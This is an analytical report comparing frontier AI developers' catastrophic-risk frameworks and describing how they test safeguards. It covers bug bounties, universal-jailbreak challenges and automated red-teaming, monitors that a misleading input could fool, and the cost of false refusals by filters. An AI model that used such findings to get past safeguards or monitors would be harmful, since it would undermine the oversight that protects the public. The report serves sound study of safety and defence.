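Meta rates a model Critical if developing it further could itself contribute to a disaster, or if deploying it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of deployment. The second test is slightly odd because Meta describes its levels as measures of risk before safeguards, yet this test depends on whether safeguards would work. A model with an alarming ability can therefore stay at High if Meta believes it can control the deployment.

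Meta would probably rate the imagined model High. It could then deploy the model only with tested safeguards that "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model", meaning one that could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. This standard is somewhat more definite than OpenAI's or Google's because it describes the result safeguards must achieve. Testers could run the same scenarios with and without the safeguards and compare the results, but they would still have to decide what counts as a substantial contribution.

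If a model is rated Critical, Meta applies the same standard to deployment and continues development only if it has also reduced the risks of development to an acceptable level. It promises to control the weights of such a model more tightly, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### Anthropic: a minimum for safeguards and a published argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The imagined finding meets the lower one, CB-1, which applies when a model can give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

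Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For its part, it plans to keep or improve its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed at that level, access checks for trusted users who need exemptions from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

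The recommendation for the industry is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but won't guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting.

The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendations is wider at the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably, and security roughly equal to the fourth level on the think tank RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments.

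Since Anthropic already applies Level 3 protections to its leading models, the finding might not require any new safeguard, but Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning publicly. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

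Anthropic's policy contains no rule that stops a release when the argument for safety is weak, apart from some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

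| Company | What serious help with a known biological weapon triggers | Standard for the safeguards | Can a biological finding halt development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security during development; misuse safeguards before external release | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, at Critical |
| Google | A safety case and a review of remaining risk before external release | They reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level" | Only if the weights are not secure enough |
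| Meta | Tested safeguards before deployment | They bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Yes, at Critical, if the risk is not acceptable |
| Anthropic | Level 3 protections or better, and a published risk analysis | They are at least as robust as the current ones | No fixed rule for this finding alone, but Anthropic may choose to pause |

### Baselines and uncertain findings

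The companies' choice of comparison affects whether a finding counts. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed comparison stops a company from arguing that each model adds only a little to the one before, but it can differ from the comparison used in a trial. The control group in the Boston laboratory trial used the internet of 2025, which may have been more helpful than the tools of 2021. If so, the trial understated uplift as OpenAI defines it.

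Most real findings are also less clear than the imagined one, so the company can't rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the 2025 rule for such cases, but the company still strengthens safeguards when in doubt.

The other companies handle doubt in different ways. OpenAI starts building safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal conclusion. Google relies on its alert thresholds. Meta classes a new catastrophic risk as Critical if it can neither adequately bound the risk with current methods nor mitigate it in the planned deployment. Read literally, that could make ignorance about a new danger a reason to stop, though much depends on how readily Meta admits that its methods have failed.

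### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's policy has changed more than its current wording suggests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the 2023 version. That version paired levels of capability with sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if the next set was not ready in time.

Anthropic had already loosened parts of this design in October 2024, when it stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. It also dropped a required safety margin meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In a review published at the time, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin, and that some tests had not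 used basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability.

Anthropic made two smaller changes later, in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the Level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

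After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its central promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's main reason was competition. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

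The second reason Anthropic gave was that AI was changing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough. AI Safety Levels therefore no longer define what future models will need, though Anthropic still uses the term for the protections it has in place today.

Anthropic replaced the promise with the recommendations to the industry, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company reported finishing in October 2026. The work was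 useful, and a deadline may well have helped to get it done, but missing the deadline would not have delayed a release.

Critics objected mainly to the withdrawal itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

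That is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker answer to the accusation that it broke a promise, because the same post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise because pausing might hurt it, employees, customers and governments were right to want a firmer commitment.

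The new system has produced some disclosures that the old one might not have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on the Risk Report of August 2026, which revealed that the filters had been missing from those conversations for eleven months. According to a summary on the investor site Webull, Anthropic had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The lapse shows that a safeguard can be off even while it remains in the policy, but its disclosure counts in favour of the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them, since Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

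Anthropic has since revised the threshold for new weapons. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to develop weapons that threatened damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, from May, the model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

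The current version is much more specific about what this means. The model would have to help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes go all the way from design to use. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz thinks replacing a scarce expert is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries about looking only at that path. A model might, for example, make a team's existing experts much faster without replacing anyone.

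### Does "sufficiently minimize" leave the decision open?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that OpenAI's requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk has almost no content. The same requirement would suit any dangerous ability, however mild or extreme, so it doesn't specify how much assurance a High model needs. The critique finds a similar gap in the biological threshold, since OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them.

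The wording fits both a model that would enable one in 10,000 novices who tried to succeed and a model that would enable all of them. The terms "acceptable", "substantially" and "strong argument" leave comparable gaps in the other companies' policies. Two honest reviewers could read the same trial, reach opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have followed the policy.

The frameworks still constrain the companies in some ways. Once OpenAI accepts that a model is High, its own policy bars it from releasing the model without safeguards and an assessment of how well they work. It has also committed to publishing its reasons for major deployments. So the frameworks specify which questions a company must answer before a release, but the company decides how good the answers must be.

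Defenders of flexible wording can reply that companies' attempts to be more exact have gone badly. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as fitting two years of earlier progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it revised the definition again and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It had earlier said that ruling out that a model had met a previous version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

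In biology, too, a precise threshold is of limited use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. A rule might require a company to halt if a model doubles the odds that a novice will succeed in the laboratory. If the company relied on a trial like Boston's and waited for a statistically significant result, it would have a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a model that met the threshold.

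This reply is convincing about capability thresholds, but it does much less to justify a flexible response. A company that has to use judgement to decide whether a model is dangerous can still commit in advance to what it will do if the answer is yes, or if it cannot tell. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the finding to judgement but fixed the consequences. Measurement problems could explain why Anthropic stopped listing tests and protections in advance. But its argument for withdrawing the promise to pause was mostly about competitors, and a reader can reject that argument while accepting the one about measurement.

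Standards for safeguards are also easier to make precise than estimates of risk. Anthropic's minimum for its filters and its jailbreak goal each compare two things the company can test. Neither measures how likely a catastrophe is, but an outsider with enough access could check whether Anthropic had met them. When OpenAI's staff select a safeguard for a deployment, they already choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. If OpenAI published those levels before running the tests, without details that would help attackers, it would answer much of the objection without having to put a number on the overall risk.

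Mowshowitz still takes the frameworks seriously, but he no longer reads them literally. He expects a company to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous without technically crossing one. He would still like companies to honour thresholds they have come to think are wrong, because people under pressure to release something are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. He accepts that a company may loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so than the present one, especially when a decision is pending.

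It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's change to the new-weapons threshold made it harder to reach, easier to reach, or simply clearer. The new wording took effect on May 26, 2026, so it applied in June, when Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers help that sounds close to the ability described in the February wording. But the February wording also required the possibility of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5 don't settle whether the model met that requirement. Whether a model crossed the threshold also mattered less than before, because under version 3 crossing it would have led to wider use of existing protections and new advice to governments, with no automatic halt.

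## How can a developer tell whether its safeguards are strong enough?

All four companies' policies usually allow a developer to release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are strong enough. Safeguards make misuse slower, more expensive and more likely to end with a closed account, but they rarely make it impossible. The developer therefore must find out how much work it takes to get past them, and then judge how many people who want to cause harm would do that much work.

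### The layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic described its plans for stricter protections in October 2024, listing access controls, filters that run while the model is answering, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. These are in addition to training the model to refuse.

| Layer | What it does | What its failure means for the others |
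|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | The filters have to catch every harmful answer the model is now willing to give |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate AI models, called classifiers, block dangerous requests and answers | Harmful answers reach the user, and only monitoring can reveal it |
| Monitoring | Software, and then people, look for signs of misuse across whole conversations | Staff don't learn which accounts to close or which jailbreaks to fix |
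| Account checks | Users have to show who they are, so a banned user can't easily return | A ban costs an attacker only a few minutes |
| Rapid response | Staff retrain the filters or restrict access after a new jailbreak | One person's jailbreak stays open to everyone who hears of it |

The layers also supply each other with information. Anthropic planned to update its filters regularly with attacks found through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for outsiders who report them. If monitoring fails, the filters become outdated, and it may take months for anyone to notice.

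A second layer of safeguards helps less the more often it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose the filters miss 5% of harmful requests and the monitoring misses 20%. If the failures are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if every request that gets past the filters also gets past the monitoring, the figure is 5%, the same as with the filters alone.

Two layers of safeguards can also fail for the same reason. The Next Web reported that one setting had switched off both blocking and logging in the 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company therefore lacked the records that might have alerted it to the missing filters.

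*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of monitoring that Anthropic has since added. After each response, Claude gives a short assessment of whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Since June, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. And because the same model holds the conversation and assesses it, an input that misleads the model into helping might also mislead it into assessing the conversation as harmless.

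### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest safeguard test to run replays a fixed set of known attacks and counts how many get through. Developers can repeat it after every change to check that previously blocked attacks are still blocked. It provides less evidence about new attacks, because a developer may well have trained its filters on the attacks in the set or on similar ones.

In an adaptive test, an attacker, either a person or a program, has a goal and a limited number of hours or requests, and can change approach whenever something fails. The test measures the effort required, such as the number of requests it took to get a harmful answer.

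The same improvement in safeguards can look much larger when tested with fixed attacks than with an attacker that adapts. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical write-up, gives results for filters that stop users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. As Anthropic improved these filters, the share of fixed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly eightyfold reduction. But an automated attacker that adapted to the filters needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. On Opus 5.5, for example, the number of requests it took for half of the attacker's sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

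Anthropic also checked real traffic, where the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Other protections improved during the same period, so the drop can't be credited to the filters alone. Still, a developer that had looked only at the fixed attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved on both models.

Estimating the effort an attack requires is useful because the developer can compare it with the effort an attacker could make. In Anthropic's hacking tests, an automated attacker usually needed 100 to 1,000 messages to complete a task with the safeguards off, and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. At most, the safeguards increased the effort required 28-fold. Having to send ten thousand messages would deter most people typing by hand, but it's a modest obstacle for someone with a script, unless monitoring leads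 to a ban long before the script finishes.

Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. The models resisted most of the attacks, and most of those that succeeded were adaptive.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic used one to test Constitutional Classifiers, its filters trained on a written set of rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the system, reports that participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all such questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with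 a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417. The whole range may be too high because the researchers calibrated it with participants' own reports of their hours.

The prototype survived this, and in February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later developed an automated attack that also defeated Constitutional Classifiers.

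The programmer Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Anthropic explained its focus on universal ones in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, arguing that the most important threat came from effective universal jailbreaks that become public and give attackers persistent guidance. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where a novice would need help with many steps over months, but less convincing for hacking, where a single answer could be enough to break into a system.

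A test's result also depends on how it defines success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of the filters. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on eight questions without finding a full universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. A method that reliably produced answers just below that threshold would have counted as a failure, though it might still have helped someone. Anthropic has since proposed a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, because some unblock only minor misbehaviour while others unblock a wide range of harm.

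### Anthropic's automated red team

By 2026, people struggled to break the newest filters in the time available. In one bounty on Anthropic's filters against biological misuse, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

Anthropic met its goal of outdoing its bounty participants with Anvil, a system in which many copies of Claude attack the safeguards in parallel. In October 2026, Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, pairing each of eight questions with each of three generations of filters. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

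A method that can find serious flaws in two days gives Anthropic a chance to fix them before a launch. But the filters had looked strong after weeks of human effort, and a better attacker still broke through them within two days.

An outsider could not easily do the same. When Anthropic turned on safeguards for the Claude model doing the attacking, those safeguards stopped 97% of its sessions, so an outsider would need a similarly strong model that would assist with the attack. Anvil could also probe the filters' scores, while an ordinary user may see only whether a request is blocked. Both advantages could shrink as open-weight models improve. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally did better when it ran on a stronger model, so each new generation of models may make the previous generation's filters easier to break.

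People still used some attack strategies that Anvil did not. Researchers sorted samples of the attacks into 54 general strategies. Both people and Anvil used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. The strategies that only people used tended to score lower, with a median of 0.38 against 0.65 for those only Anvil used. Even so, a developer that replaced its bounty with Anvil would have missed a third of the strategies in the sample.

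Government testers can be independent of a developer and still have access to its internal information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving two government testing bodies, one American and one British, direct access to the scores from the company's filters. The company and the testers were in touch daily at critical stages. Anthropic found that long collaborations like this uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could.

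### When testers find nothing

A search that finds no jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. The "divide three by the number of runs" rule from capability testing also works approximately for red-teaming, with hours in place of runs. If testers spend 1,700 hours and find no universal jailbreak, the developer can be 95% confident only that similar testers would find no more than about one per 570 hours. At that rate, outsiders who put in 10,000 hours a year might still find as many as 17 a year.

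That calculation favors the developer because it assumes that outsiders search in the same way as the testers. Some outsiders will be more skilled, and some will use methods that didn't exist during the test. They can also keep trying after the testers have stopped, for as long as the model is available. If one of them succeeds and publishes the method, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

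Anthropic's results show how misleading a failed search for attacks can be. The company's previous automated red-teaming system completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks against a protected model, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. A better attacker could therefore complete at least 43 of the 49 tasks that the previous system had failed.

Human experts had also found few ways past the safeguards. Two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Another comparison paired six hacking tasks with four versions of the protected system. Experts attempted 22 of the 24 pairs and reported success in 11, but Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 pairs,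 finding its first way in after half an hour to three and a half hours.

Anthropic's strict rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but it is less suitable for estimating risk, because a real attacker has no reason to use only one model. An attacker could get the hardest part of an attack from a protected model and the rest from an unprotected one, and the victim would be harmed just as much as if one model had supplied everything.

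When testers find no way past a model's safeguards, the developer can check how good the testers are at finding weaknesses. It could give them a version of the filters with a known weakness and record how often and how quickly they find it. If they usually miss it, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

### The safety case

A developer needs a safety case, not just test results, to establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument of the kind Google calls for at its Critical tier. Developers borrowed the idea from fields such as defence.

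Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. Once capability tests can no longer support that argument, the developer needs a control case, arguing that protections keep the risk low even though the model could be dangerous.

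Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a control case for an imaginary developer. The attackers they had in mind are novices acting alone, with less than $30,000 each. The developer argues that its AI assistant does not push expected harm above a set threshold, and supports this with three claims:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
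- As long as the safeguards and the developer's procedures stay in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is deployed.

Most of the work goes into showing that the risk stays below the threshold. Experts write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour. To make the results meaningful, the developer hires red-teamers who are better at this than the average novice and pays them well for success. None of them should own shares in the developer.

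Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer doesn't actually ban red-teamers. Instead, a second team works out how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to a red-teamer's total whenever they do something that would have led to a ban.

The developer then turns hours into risk. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

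where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t will succeed. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the risk once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

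In the formula, safeguards count as a delay. If a novice with an unprotected model would have a 10% chance of success after 300 hours, and getting the necessary requests past the safeguards takes another 500 hours, the novice needs 800 hours to reach the same chance with the protected model. If hardly anyone would persist that long, the safeguards have removed most of the added risk, even though people can get past them.

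In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer continues red-teaming after launch, watches for jailbreaks on social media and buys them on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had to do months of work.

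The one-month rule therefore depends heavily on the type of attack. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when a few requests could cause serious harm or when the harm follows quickly, as with some kinds of hacking. They also call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as that attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate. They respond by choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would lead to false alarms and needless costs for companies.

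Automated attackers are a newer difficulty. The case relies on red-teamers being more capable than novices. If a novice can get something like Anvil, that is no longer true of red-teamers working by hand, and the developer would have to include automated attacks in its own tests.

### An example with invented numbers

A much simpler version of the calculation shows where the uncertainty lies. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of misuse, that 2% of them get past the safeguards and keep access for long enough to matter, and that the model then raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. The expected number of extra successes is

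1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 per year.

| Factor | Invented value | Where a developer would get it |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt the misuse each year | 1,000 | Mostly a guess, with detected cases as a partial check |
| Share who keep access long enough | 2% | Red-teaming measures the effort required; the number of attackers who would make that effort is a guess |
| Added chance of success | 5 percentage points | Capability evaluations and uplift trials, extrapolated from stand-in tasks to a real attack |

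Red-teaming directly informs only the 2% figure, and only in part. If testers need 200 hours to get past the safeguards, the developer still has to guess how many attackers would spend that long.

Records of detected misuse, such as those Anthropic published in September 2026, help a little in estimating the number of attempts, but nobody knows what share of attempts monitoring catches. If a developer catches 50 people in a year and believes they are 5% of those attempting misuse, it will estimate a total of 1,000. If it actually caught half, the total was only 100.

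A tenfold error in any one factor changes the estimate tenfold. The model would add ten successes a year if there were 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, and one per decade if there were only 100. If all three factors were ten times too low, the true figure would be 1,000 successes a year, and if all were ten times too high, it would be one in a thousand years. Errors rarely all run in the same direction. But even if they are independent, and each factor has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, the 90% range for the result runs roughly from one success every 54 years to 54 a year.

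The developer also has to multiply the expected number of extra successes by the damage each would do. One extra success a year might be tolerable for a minor fraud, but it would be catastrophic if each success killed a thousand people. Even a 1% chance of such a success each year would mean ten expected deaths a year.

With so much uncertainty, the calculation is a poor way to prove that a risk is acceptable, but it is useful for comparing safeguards. If stronger filters cut the share of attackers who keep access from 2% to 1%, they halve the added risk, whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000. A developer can also start with the risk it will accept and calculate how strong its safeguards must be. If it accepts at most one extra success per decade and keeps the other two guesses, it has to cut the 2% to 0.2%. The red team can then test against that target, and outsiders can argue about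 the guesses behind it.

The average can also hide a month of much higher risk. Suppose a universal jailbreak becomes public and the share with access jumps from 2% to 50% until staff fix it a month later. For a quick attack, the expected number of extra successes that year rises from one to three, and more than two thirds of them come from that month. For a slow attack, the increase would be much smaller because few people could finish before the fix. Rapid response is therefore most valuable for harms that take long enough for staff to intervene.

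### The cost of false alarms

A developer could make its biological filters very hard to beat by blocking nearly everything to do with biology, but this would also block harmless requests. The early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers had this problem to a lesser degree. It withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version increased refusals by 0.38%. By January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* had reached a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

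The average rate of false refusals can be negligible even when a small group is refused often. Suppose that working biologists send 0.1% of all requests and receive all of the false refusals. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filters refuse half of what biologists ask. Some of them may be developing vaccines, and the equivalent group in cybersecurity includes people who fix the flaws that attackers exploit. A developer should therefore measure false refusals separately for the professions most likely to encounter them.

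Real attackers are rare, so even a quite accurate safeguard flags mostly innocent people. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 78 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for monitoring, since staff can review the most urgent cases first and the wrongly flagged users never notice. If the same system blocked conversations automatically, it would block about 128 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

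False alarms can also make the safeguards less effective. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless conversations may overlook the dangerous one, and frustrated customers may move to a model with weaker protections.

The number of false refusals worth accepting depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose stricter filters would reduce the expected number of extra successful misuses from 1 to 0.5 a year but wrongly refuse another million requests. That is two million false refusals for each misuse prevented, which seems worthwhile if a misuse could kill thousands of people, but not if it is petty fraud. The developer can reduce false refusals by vetting certain professionals and loosening the filters only for them, though this makes their accounts more valuable to steal.

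## How should a developer choose between declining, deferring and accepting?

Once a developer has estimated the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, it has to decide whether a release is worth that risk. The same estimate can support different decisions. A small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon would be hard to justify for a model that writes slightly better advertising copy than the last one, but might be easier to justify for a model that a few hundred vetted scientists will use to develop vaccines.

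### What to weigh

The developer has to consider whether anyone could undo the harm, as well as how severe and likely it is. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading in the way a bank can refund stolen money. OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability under its framework only if the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The release itself may also be hard to undo, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

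Giving a model only to users the company has checked shuts out most potential attackers and may keep much of the benefit. This matters especially in hacking, where defenders and attackers want the same ability. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a post by an AI developer, points out that attackers could use such a model against the many systems that are still unpatched.

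The benefit to other users is easy to overstate, because most of them already have a fairly good model and gain only the improvement over it.

Deferring a release is worthwhile only if someone uses the time; otherwise the same harm starts later. Staff might strengthen the filters, an outside laboratory might finish a trial, or maintainers might patch their software. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time to improve its protections.

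A developer has good reason to accept a deployment if the worst plausible harm is limited or very unlikely, the developer can withdraw the model, and users gain a lot that they can't get elsewhere. It should usually defer if it can name work that would change the decision and take weeks or months. Declining is the better choice if the harm would be severe and permanent and no available safeguard would reduce it enough, or if the benefit is so small that even a modest risk outweighs it.

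### A worked example

Suppose a developer expects to replace a new model after 12 months. If released today, the model would produce 10 units of benefit and 12 units of harm a month. Two months of work on safeguards would cut the harm to 3 units a month. These numbers are invented, and a unit can be any measure the developer uses for both benefit and harm.

- Releasing now gives 12 × (10 − 12) = −24.
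- Waiting two months gives 10 × (10 − 3) = 70.
- Declining gives 0.

The developer should wait, even though waiting loses two months of benefit. If the work succeeds, any delay shorter than 12 months is better than both alternatives.

Now suppose a rival has already released a similar model. Most people who would misuse the developer's model could misuse the rival's instead, so only a quarter of the harm is due to this release. The release then causes 3 units of harm a month without the extra safeguards and 0.75 with them. Releasing now gives 12 × (10 − 3) = 84, and waiting gives 10 × (10 − 0.75) = 92.5. Waiting is still better, but only slightly. Each month of delay lowers the total for waiting by 9.25 units, so releasing now would be better if the delay were longer than about three months.

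This calculation favours release too much because it counts only a quarter of the harm but all of the benefit. If attackers can switch to the rival's model, most customers probably can too. If the benefit is also cut to a quarter, or 2.5 units a month, releasing now gives −6 and waiting gives 17.5.

| | No rival | Rival has released; only the harm discounted | Rival has released; harm and benefit discounted |
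|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −24 | 84 | −6 |
| Wait two months | 70 | 92.5 | 17.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that discounts the harm from its model because of competition should also discount the benefit, unless it has a specific reason to think its users couldn't switch to a competitor's model.

### Why a deferral needs conditions for resuming

The figure of 70 applies only if the work on safeguards succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is only one in five, and the harm stays at 12 units a month if the work fails. If the developer declines the release when the work fails, waiting is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 on average. If it releases the model after two months regardless, it loses 20 units each time the work fails, and the average falls to 14 − 0.8 × 20 = −2, so deferring is valuable only if the developer is prepared to decline the release afterward.

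A developer that defers a release should decide in advance what counts as success, because this will be difficult to judge fairly after two months of lost sales. A date alone is a poor condition, because it will arrive whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. A better condition might be that an automated attacker needs at least ten times as many requests to get a harmful answer, and that an outside tester has confirmed this. The developer should also name the people who will judge the result, set a date for their decision and state what happens if the work has failed.

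Conditions also keep a deferral from lasting longer than necessary. In the example without a rival, each month of waiting after the safeguards are ready means a loss of 7 units.

Some conditions may depend on people outside the company. Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. A developer worried about hacking could, for example, wait until the maintainers of certain widely used programs have patched the flaws its model found.

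### Why averages mislead for rare catastrophes

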